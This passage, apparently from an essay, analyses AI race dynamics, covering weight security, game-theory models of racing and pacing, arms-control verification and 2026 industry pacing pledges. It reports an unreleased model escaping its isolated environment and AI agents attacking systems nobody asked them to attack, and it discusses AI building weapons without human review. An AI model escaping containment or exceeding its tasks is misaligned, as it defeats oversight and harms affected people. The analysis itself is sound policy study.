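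Secrecy also makes review worse, because fewer people see the design and can spot mistakes in it, and the leader can't ask outside experts. If a radar engineer who specializes in decoys has no clearance, the reviewers may approve a tracking model that the engineer would have rejected.

### Security at the leading laboratories

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND devised a five-level security scale for model weights. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop hackers working for governments. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that in early December 2026 the Financial Times cited security reviews that put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in its August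 risk report, Anthropic had described state attackers with previously unknown hacking methods as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer could reliably stop them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives developers much the same rating in a discussion of unreleased models, the ones a rival would most want to steal.

Less capable attackers have also got in. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes a 2023 break-in to OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of its AI designs. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, hacked OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. Neither case shows that anyone could have taken a model's weights, but even messages about a design can save a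 rival a long search.

The companies have started hiring from American intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, thinks they need to do much more, including cutting their systems off from outside networks, controlling their supply chains more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of AI (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

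This makes security a disadvantage in a race. If it lengthens the work on each task from four weeks to five, the leader's plan takes 40 weeks instead of 35. A rival that skips both security and review still needs only 20, so the leader needs a head start of more than 20 weeks, instead of 15, to finish first.

The leader also has to start improving its security before the plan begins. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, as War on the Rocks points out. A state could do the work in military laboratories that already have such facilities and supply chains. But if it uses a company's AI, a rival can still try to steal that AI from the company.

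Small weekly risks add up even in a short plan. If the leader has a 3% chance of a leak each week, it has a 65% chance of avoiding one for the first 14 weeks, before the flight tests.

### When a rival uncovers a secret

A rival may find a hidden step more alarming than one it was allowed to see. Suppose the leader disguises its first interceptor test as a satellite launch, and a rival sees through it. As in the earlier example, the rival starts from a 10% chance of a nationwide shield, and thinks a test 90% likely if the state is building one and 60% likely if it is only protecting bases. Now suppose a state building a shield would disguise the test with a probability of 90%, and a state protecting bases with a probability of 30%. The rival's new estimate is

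$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 33\%$$

If the state had announced the test, the estimated chance that it was building a shield would have fallen to about 2%, assuming that states building shields announce such tests 10% of the time and states protecting bases do so 70% of the time. This reassurance wouldn't last, because once states building shields learned that announcements calm their rivals, they would announce their tests too.

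Being caught hiding steps can damage trust well beyond the plan itself. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same collection as Mueller, expect major AI advances to stay fairly visible because companies profit from publicising them. But they warn that governments could use this commercial work as cover for military projects, which would create suspicion. A rival that uncovers one false satellite launch will be more suspicious of the next real one. Hidden progress also makes it harder to agree on restraint later.

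The software-repair coalition has the most to lose from this kind of discovery, because a secret tool for finding flaws looks just like preparation for an attack. The coalition can reduce the danger by announcing that the tool exists while keeping the tool itself secure.

### Leaving the revealing steps until last

The leader can also expose its purpose for less time by starting with steps that are hard to see or have many uses. The missile-defence plan already starts with the design and the tracking model. The factory could come next, since a state can use a rocket plant for satellites as well as interceptors.

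Simply moving the interceptor factory ahead of the flight tests would backfire. A rival that saw it in week 14 would raise its estimate of a nationwide shield from 10% to 64%, with 21 weeks still to go. The leader would have to build a plant that reveals much less. Suppose it builds one for satellite launchers, which it would be equally likely to want under either plan, and switches the plant to interceptors during deployment. Suppose too that the start of deployment tells rivals as much as the dedicated factory did:

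| | Original order | Rocket plant before tests |
|---|---|---|
| Week 14 | Flight tests start; rival's estimate 14% | Work on the plant starts; estimate 10% |
| Week 21 | Work on the interceptor factory starts; estimate 73% | Flight tests start; estimate 14% |
| Week 28 | Deployment starts | Deployment starts; estimate 73% |
| Time from the first test to the end | 21 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Time for which the purpose is fairly clear | 14 weeks | 7 weeks |

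The new order weakens racing more than the rival's other responses. A rival that starts its own shield at the first test and skips review finishes a week before the leader under the original order, but six weeks after the leader under the new one. A rival that waits until it is fairly sure has only seven weeks to attack, and less time to produce decoys. But an attack in those weeks would do more damage, because the leader would already have paid for almost everything.

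Human oversight suffers because the leader builds the plant before anyone has seen an interceptor hit a target. If the tests fail, reviewers will be under pressure to accept a design that suits the plant. If they insist on a new design, the leader has to repeat the design and the tests and then refit the plant, which extends the plan to week 56, or 35 weeks after the first test. In the original order, a failed test also leaves 35 weeks until the end, because the leader repeats the same two steps but has no plant to refit. So if the first tests fail, the new order loses its whole advantage, and the shield arrives seven weeks later than in the original order.

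A visible step that is slow to copy usually belongs at the end. Doing it early may discourage a follower from competing, but it also gives a determined rival the most time to copy it. Suppose a rival sees each result after a week, skips review, and copies four of the five results in two weeks each and the difficult one in 12. If the difficult result comes first, the rival catches up during the later steps and finishes in week 35, level with the leader, compared with week 45 if it comes last.

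The software-repair coalition can gain even more from reordering its steps. In its original plan, it finishes the flaw finder in week 11 and must guard it for 24 weeks, until the rollout ends. It could instead build the repair tool second, test it at the water utilities on flaws that are already public, and build the flaw finder fourth. The finder would then be ready in week 25 and need guarding for only ten weeks. Rivals would also see repairs before they heard about a tool that attackers would want. However, the trial would show only that the repair tool works on known flaws, so the coalition would start the rollout with less evidence about new ones.

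### Fewer steps and quicker reviews

Merging steps speeds up the plan and leaves rivals fewer intermediate results to copy. If the leader gives its AI all five missile-defence tasks as one order and reviews only the finished shield, the plan takes 20 weeks of work and three of review. But reviewing each part as carefully as before would still take 15 weeks, and a three-week review leaves only about three working days for each part.

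Merging also means finding mistakes later. Suppose each task has a 10% chance of a serious fault, reviewers always find it, and a fault anywhere in the merged plan means starting again. The merged plan succeeds at the first attempt with a probability of $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$, so it takes an average of

$$\frac{23}{0.9^5} \approx 39 \text{ weeks}$$

The five-step plan also takes about 39 weeks on average, because the leader repeats only the faulty task. If the chance of a fault in each task is above 10%, merging makes the plan slower. But if the AI works eight times faster, the merged plan takes an average of nine weeks and the separate steps take 19. Merging then saves time unless the chance of a fault is above 25%, so leaders will be more tempted to merge steps as AI improves.

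A rival that learns of a merged plan also has more reason to attack, because it can't wait for a later step to see where the plan is going. An attack would set the leader back further, since people wouldn't yet have checked any of the work that survived.

The leader can cut seven weeks from the plan without giving up any review by having the AI work on the interceptor design and the tracking model at the same time, with a separate team of reviewers for each. But the leader then needs twice as many experts while the two tasks overlap, and someone has to check that the two results work together.

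A riskier method is to start each task while people are still reviewing the one before. At the original speed, the reviewers are never more than one step behind, and the leader can throw away work that depends on a rejected result. If the AI works eight times faster, it can switch on the shield after two and a half weeks, a week before anyone has finished checking the interceptor design. The leader can limit this risk by letting the AI work ahead only on designs and simulations, and holding back the factory and deployment until people have approved every earlier step.

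AI can also help people review. If this cuts each review from three weeks to one, the leader needs a head start of only five weeks over a rival that skips review. If one AI reviewer misses a serious fault 20% of the time, three that make unrelated mistakes will all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if all three learned about decoys from the same recordings, the second and third may miss the same new kind of decoy as the first, and so add very little.

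| Version of the plan | Weeks at normal speed | Weeks if AI works eight times faster | What people have approved when deployment starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks in turn | 35 | 17.5 | Everything so far |
| Design and tracking model side by side | 28 | 14 | Everything so far |
| One-week reviews with AI help | 25 | 7.5 | Everything so far, relying partly on AI |
| Each task starts during the previous review | 23 | 5.5 | All but the factory at normal speed, nothing with faster AI |
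| One merged task and one review | 23 | 5.5 | Nothing |
| No review | 20 | 2.5 | Nothing |

In the bottom row, the leader gains 15 weeks and no longer has a handicap against a careless rival. But the AI now has a single order to build a shield over a whole country, and it has to invent the weapons, acquire the materials and run the factories without consulting the leader. This is no longer a bounded task in any useful sense, even if the order has a deadline. The leader has given up the checks that were its reason for splitting the plan into tasks, so it can't reject a bad design before the AI builds thousands of copies. The leader's safety depends almost entirely on the AI's designers having made no serious mistakes.

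### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent and offers a way to go faster without removing people altogether. He expects general AI to consist of many services, each doing a particular kind of job, such as translating, designing, testing or developing new services. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this arrangement to the way institutions run large projects. Planners propose options, decision-makers choose between them, and separate units carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets while others watch for problems.

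Drexler explains why oversight needn't slow AI research by distinguishing three things people can do: participate in the research, guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it for danger. Only participation has to happen inside the research process, where it may cause delays. People could therefore leave the routine work of improving algorithms to AI and still decide what the research is for and when to intervene.

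This argument covers only part of the leader's plan, because Drexler limits it to basic AI technology and expects many applications that affect the world directly to need extensive human involvement. Interceptors and repairs to hospital software are applications of this kind. His approach would help the leader build better AI before the plan starts, which would shorten the work on each task but not the reviews. It could also provoke rivals, because AI research that runs without people taking part is very close to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose for sabotage.

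He also describes how advanced AI could prepare the world for dangerous AI agents. AI systems would first compete in simulations, some inventing attacks and others inventing defences. People would then deploy the best defences with far more resources than any attacker was likely to have, and keep watch for new threats. He wants these defences to be impartial, as the software repairs could be but a missile shield allowed to only one state could not.

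Drexler doesn't explain how to do this against resistance. One of his headings reads "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities", and he explicitly sets aside questions about what people will want and how they will see one another. He does warn of "preemptive opposition from powerful actors", but as an objection to a different proposal, in which a single AI agent takes control of the world. The missile-defence plan could provoke the same opposition.

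In a later essay, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he writes more directly about rivals. If one power became confident of winning a race for decisive AI advantage, an adversary might see this as a threat to its existence and strike first. He thinks governments can study defensive options without provoking anyone, because they already make contingency plans for advanced AI. That seems plausible for studies, but the argument doesn't extend to building a shield. For deployment, he relies on coordination and verification, which the leading power can't provide alone.

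### Whether a large lead is enough

A leader that is far enough ahead might not need to hide, reorder or merge anything. Epoch AI puts the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, or about 30 weeks. That is twice the head start that the 35-week plan needs against a rival that skips review. If that gap were a true head start, an American leader could review every step and still finish 15 weeks before a Chinese rival working from nothing, though its American competitors are much closer.

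But a long lead protects mainly against rivals that race. It protects less against those that copy, because a copier's final delay doesn't depend on how far behind it started. A lead also does little to stop rivals from preparing defences with weapons they already have. And it may make an attack more likely, because a rival with no hope of catching up has fewer alternatives.

Drexler distinguishes "supercapabilities", abilities far beyond anything that exists today, from "superpowers", in Bostrom's sense, which an AI has only if nobody else comes close. An AI that can design a missile shield in an afternoon may not give its owner a lasting advantage if a rival's AI can design a way round it within hours. Drexler accepts that AI research could speed up so much that whoever has the best private tools pulls far ahead. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect no substantial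 gap between the major powers, and think that any state with a lead will be unsure how large it is or how long it will last.

That uncertainty is a strong reason not to rely on a lead. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows what others are developing in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. A leader that thinks it is 30 weeks ahead can use the time to keep its reviews, but it would be rash to stop guarding its designs. The software-repair coalition depends much less on its lead. If it builds the flaw finder as its fourth step, it only has to stay ahead of attackers for the ten weeks between finishing the tool and completing the rollout.

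## Disclosure, joint plans and agreed restraint

Hiding, reordering and merging steps make it harder for rivals to respond, but don't make them want to respond any less. A leader can instead use the visibility of its plan to change what rivals want. It can show them that the plan doesn't threaten them, offer them a part in it, or agree with them on limits that each side can check. How well this works depends on how soon each side learns what the other is doing.

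### How prompt news can end a race

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing a dangerous technology. Each advances at the same speed until it stops, after which it can't restart. A firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. A disaster can end both firms' profits for good, but only while at least one firm is still advancing. The 1983 patent-race model, which Fudenberg also worked on, doesn't include this risk.

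Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At first, advancing adds more to a firm's profits than it puts at risk. But the danger grows, and eventually a firm would rather stop if its rival had stopped. Either firm can then stop, knowing that the other will see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go on. In a simple example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, and the rate of disaster $\lambda(t)$ rises over time. The race ends when

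$$\lambda(t) = \alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 a year, and the rate of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows continuously at 40% a year, the firms stop after 2.3 years.

Slow news can remove this limit. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the disaster can still happen in the meantime. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits, and $r$ the rate at which firms discount the future. The table uses one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a constant rate of disaster ($r = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.25$, $\lambda = 1$). It gives the value of a firm's future for every 1 it now earns per year:

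| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | $1/r$ | 10 |
| Both race for ever | $1/(r + \lambda - \alpha + \beta)$ | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | $1/(r + \lambda + \beta)$ | 0.74 |

Each firm wants to stop if the other will, but to race if the other will never stop. If news of a stop takes an average of $1/\omega$ years to arrive, endless racing can sustain itself when

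$$\omega < \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda - \alpha + \beta} = \frac{1}{15}$$

The average delay would have to be more than 15 years. That limit is so high because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If the firms discounted the future at 100% a year instead of 10%, the limit would be a year and a half.

When news arrives faster than this, the firms always stop eventually. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so they may race past the point where they would have stopped with instant news. When news is fast enough, the maximum average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

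### Why faster news can hurt at first

So far, each firm has known that the other is sensible. Now suppose each fears that the other may be a fanatic that will never stop. With the same numbers, and each firm giving the other only about an 8% chance of being sensible, the outcome depends on the delay in a surprising way:

| Average delay of news | What two sensible firms do |
|---|---|
| 2.3 to 4 years | Either stop together at once or race for ever |
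| 0.56 to 2.3 years | Race for ever |
| Under 0.56 years | May stop, because a firm is now willing to go first |

Suppose the firms have agreed on a date to stop. Each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. If proof takes years, waiting for it is too dangerous, so a sensible firm stops on the date. If proof comes somewhat sooner, the risk of waiting is low enough that both keep going while they wait, so neither ever gets proof. If proof comes very quickly, a firm can risk stopping first, because a sensible rival will soon follow. Even when proof is instant, Fudenberg and Koh can guarantee only that, in this example, the chance of two sensible firms racing for ever is below about 30%.

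Such low trust is enough for a stop here only because disaster is otherwise so likely. But the pattern suggests that partial disclosure can do harm. Two states that have agreed to halt could be worse off if new satellites let them check on each other slightly sooner. They could be better off again only if the checks became much faster.

### Keeping development level with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms can slow down, pause and start again. Each chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at its own steady speed $g$, below 1, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. Pacing means staying level with safety research, and racing means going at full speed regardless.

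If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha - \beta)$, because its own progress helps it more than its rival's hurts. If the rate of disaster is lower than this, racing is worth more than pacing even when both do it, so lasting restraint is impossible. If a firm expects its rival to race whatever happens, its own racing adds $(1-g)\alpha$ to the growth of its profits. If the rate of disaster is higher than this, it does better by slowing down at least briefly, even alone. When the rate is constant, this gives

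$$\begin{aligned}
\lambda < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta) &: \text{ only racing}\\
(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \le \lambda \le (1-g)\alpha &: \text{ racing or pacing}\\
\lambda > (1-g)\alpha &: \text{ only pacing}
\end{aligned}$$

"Only racing" here means that the firms can't pace indefinitely from a position level with safety. "Only pacing" means that racing whatever happens is no longer stable.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = ½$, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.7, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. The firm earns about 1.5% less by pacing until the rival catches up than by racing from the start, so it would not slow down alone.

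In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while a follower keeps racing until it catches up. A leader that is very far ahead of safety won't wait, because it would face too much danger in the meantime and give up too much growth. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

### How long progress can stay hidden

A firm can break its word without anyone noticing at first, because its internal models are ahead of its public ones. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm releases a capability a fixed lag $L$ after developing it. The firm's rival sees the capability only on release, when the capability also starts to earn money and create danger.

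A firm that secretly races gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival sees anything. The rival then races too, but never closes the gap. Measured from the first secret release, and in proportion to profits at that time, cheating is worth

$$B(L) = \int_0^L e^{-(r - \alpha + \beta g + \lambda)s}\,ds + e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds$$

The first part covers the time before the rival's response reaches the market, and the second covers the race that follows. Continued pacing is worth

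$$P(0) = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha - \beta)}$$

With the same numbers, a discount rate of $r = 3$ and a rate of disaster of 0.7, pacing is worth $1/2.5 = 0.4$ and cheating is worth

$$B(L) = \frac{1}{2.2} - e^{-2.2L}\left(\frac{1}{2.2} - \frac{1}{2.7}\right)$$

This is 0.37 if the rival notices at once and 0.45 if it never does. The two options are equal when $e^{-2.2L} = 0.648$, so the longest lag that pacing can survive is $L^* \approx 0.20$ units of time. More danger allows a longer lag:

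| Rate of disaster | Longest hidden lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

If the unit is a year, 0.20 is about ten weeks. That isn't an estimate for real AI companies, since a discount rate of 3 would mean that they value a dollar next year at five cents today. But the effect of review on the lag does apply to them. A company that checks each finished model for three months before releasing it has a hidden lag of at least three months, so careful checking can make restraint harder to sustain. As a remedy, Fudenberg and Koh propose letting outsiders see unreleased models, for example by placing evaluators such as METR inside the companies.

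### Where the two plans differ from the firms

In each model, both firms fear a shared disaster, and neither can take a final step that defeats the other. The missile-defence plan differs in both respects. The leader wants a working shield, which would be a disaster for its rival. The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if the cheater expects to suffer from that race, and a state that can switch on its shield before anyone responds has little to fear from it.

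For this plan, the longest safe delay in detecting cheating depends on how much work is left. Suppose both sides agree to stop after the flight tests. A leader that cheats and skips its reviews needs eight weeks to build the factory and deploy the shield. If its rival needs five weeks to produce enough decoys, it has to discover the cheating within three. If AI does the leader's work eight times faster, the factory and deployment take one week, so even instant discovery is too late unless the rival has also become faster. An agreement would then have to stop the plan earlier or let the rival keep its decoys ready.

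The two sides share one danger. An AI that designs and builds weapons without review might harm the state that ordered the work as well as the target. Rivals that can't agree on whether anyone may have a shield could still agree that nobody may skip the reviews.

The software-repair plan is closer to the models. Criminals with a tool that finds software flaws threaten hospitals in every country, and completing the repairs harms only the attackers.

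### Critch's pivotal process

A leader can also share the work. Critch thinks that just intending to perform a pivotal act makes others race. He proposes a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each carry out part of a change and no single one imposes it. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any computers that seem to be running rogue AI. Some companies or states might design the devices while others build them or install them in their own territory.

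The change would then come piece by piece, without a laboratory that everyone suspects of planning to remake the world. Critch argues that the attempt is safer and more practical, but he doesn't predict success. He accepts that getting so many institutions to cooperate is usually harder than acting alone.

Yudkowsky thought the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague about the coercion involved. He asked whether a "way more secure" internet meant that superhuman AIs would rewrite every system to account even for flaws in the chips. He also asked whether the plan included killing political leaders who refused to let anyone monitor their countries' computers.

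Other commenters raised practical problems. One thought that a non-nuclear pulse device would need a conventional explosive, which would make it something like a missile, and asked what it would do if it were in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China. Another suspected that any software complex enough to recognise rogue AI could itself be hacked.

These objections are strongest against the pulse devices, which work only if they also reach countries that refuse to take part. Making the internet more secure, which is roughly what the software-repair coalition intends to do, needs much less force. If a country declines the repairs, its own power grid stays exposed, but everyone else's still becomes safer. Each member could run the trial on its own water utilities and check the repair tool independently. The coalition would need to coerce countries outside it only if attackers could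 use those countries' unrepaired computers to do large-scale damage elsewhere.

A shared missile shield is harder to imagine. President Reagan offered to share Strategic Defense Initiative technology with the Soviet Union, but at the Reykjavik summit in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev answered that the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for dairies. Even a credible offer wouldn't suit a state that wants to keep its power to threaten others.

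### Reassurance and its price

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller proposes reassurance as an alternative to "protect and preempt". A state makes its rivals less afraid of what will happen if they don't attack, instead of making an attack harder. Promises alone do little, because a state planning to dominate its rivals would make the same ones. A reassuring step has to be one that such a state would refuse to take.

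The leader of the missile-defence plan could limit its factory to a few hundred interceptors and let its rival count them. If that keeps the shift in power below the 25-point threshold from the earlier bargaining example, the rival has no reason to attack. But the rival also keeps its deterrent, so the leader gives up the decisive outcome in exchange for peace.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in a 1972 treaty, which allowed each side two sites with at most 100 interceptors at each. Each side checked the other with its own satellites and other technical means, and both promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide anything. Verification worked without inspectors in the factories because large radars and launch sites are visible from space.

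The software-repair coalition gives up much less by reassuring its rivals. It can publish the order in which it will repair systems, accept engineers from rival countries, and report flaws to whoever maintains the affected program, including companies in those countries. It loses the chance to exploit the flaws itself, but that doesn't matter if it only wants to repair them.

### What disclosure gives away

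Openness can also help an attacker. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it endangers the side being monitored. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who search for hidden weapons also learn where a government keeps its forces and how it protects its leaders, which would help anyone planning to bomb it.

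Suppose a state gains 30 by cheating unnoticed and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors need more than a 60% chance of catching it to make cheating unattractive. Suppose also that an honest state gains 5 from the agreement but loses 10 from exposing its secrets if inspections are certain to catch any cheating, and proportionately less if they are weaker. The honest state will then accept only inspections with at most a 50% chance of catching cheating, so no agreement is possible, even though both sides want one. If inspectors could learn the same facts while seeing half as many secrets, the honest state would accept inspections of any strength.

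Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place the most troublesome technologies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Their military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely. They are also built into many other military and civilian systems, so a close look reveals a lot about those systems too. AI seems to fall into this zone because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

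Parts of a plan can lie outside the dead zone even if AI as a whole doesn't. The leader gives away little by showing a rival its interceptor factory, because the rival's satellites have probably found it already, but sharing the tracking model would help the rival build better decoys. It is therefore much safer for the leader to disclose how many interceptors it has than how well they work.

The flaw finder is a harder case because anyone who can examine it thoroughly can probably also use it. The coalition could let foreign engineers submit programs for repair without giving them the tool. The engineers would learn that the tool repairs what they submit, but they would still have to trust the coalition not to use it for attacks elsewhere.

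### How MIRI's agreement would check compliance

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose an international agreement that would avoid part of this problem by counting chips. It would forbid training runs above a set amount of computation and allow smaller ones under supervision. States would register their AI chips and move all but the smallest clusters to sites that inspectors can monitor. The inspectors would also check how the chips were used.

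The cut-off for unmonitored clusters is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the limit on training is $10^{24}$ operations. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, but perhaps only 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the limit, so a small hidden cluster isn't much use for training large models. A cluster of 750, roughly the threshold in the American chip rule of November, could reach it in under six weeks.

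Advanced chips are easier to track than research, because few companies can make them and large numbers of them need a lot of power. Better algorithms weaken the limit by getting more out of the same computation, so the agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would have to rely more on whistleblowers and intelligence services to verify that ban.

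Gathering chips at known sites makes them easier to monitor and easier to bomb. Under MAIM, the form of deterrence based on sabotage, this vulnerability would be an advantage, because either side could stop a rival that broke the agreement. But a state that fears a surprise attack might see the vulnerability as a reason not to sign.

The agreement would also have little effect on the two plans, because it restricts the development of more capable AI but lets people keep using existing systems. A leader whose AI can already design an interceptor could continue with all five steps, so its rivals would need a separate agreement about the shield.

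### Voluntary pacing in 2026

AI companies tested a much weaker kind of restraint in 2026. In January, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

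OpenAI slowed down the next month, after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated environment. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. This fits the prediction that firms slow down when they think the danger is greater, though one company's response to its own accident is weak evidence.

Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

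1. Companies give independent evaluators much the same access as employees, so that outsiders can check what they promise.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

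Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step shortens the hidden lag if evaluators can report on unreleased models.

Competitors welcomed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the shift towards safety would have a downside but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk also responded favourably. Karpf nevertheless objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that the call came from the company that was winning. If everyone slowed down at once, the leader would keep its lead, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium it has to let the others catch up.

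Agreeing on details proved harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and says the frontier developers are unlikely to all agree easily on one.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the first stage of training, originally due to start in November, will now start in January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI.

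In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the announcement, Amodei (2026) proposed laws that would make every frontier company do more. He suggested an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of only two to three days for the training delay, measured by when dangerous capabilities arrive, and thinks this is slightly too low. The delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. The waiting periods do more, since they apply to one model after another:

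| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. A 14-day wait would postpone it by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by only 126, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and 126 days is about a third of a year. These figures all come from one model of a process that hasn't happened yet, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

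Critics wanted much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but doubts Anthropic's broader strategy of staying at the front to raise the industry's standards, because this also makes others race.

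*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. It is too early to tell whether any competitor will match the delay. If the estimate of two to three days is right, Anthropic has given up very little of its lead, and rivals' responses to it would be weak evidence of what they would do if a leader made a real sacrifice. Six weeks of extra review for each of five tasks would set the leader back 30 weeks, about the whole average gap between American and Chinese models.

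Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows. He proposes that the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping first in this way is worthwhile only if the rival learns of it quickly and there is a good enough chance that the rival is willing to follow.

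An American slowdown could also slow China down without an agreement. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. That would mainly hold back rivals that depend on copying.
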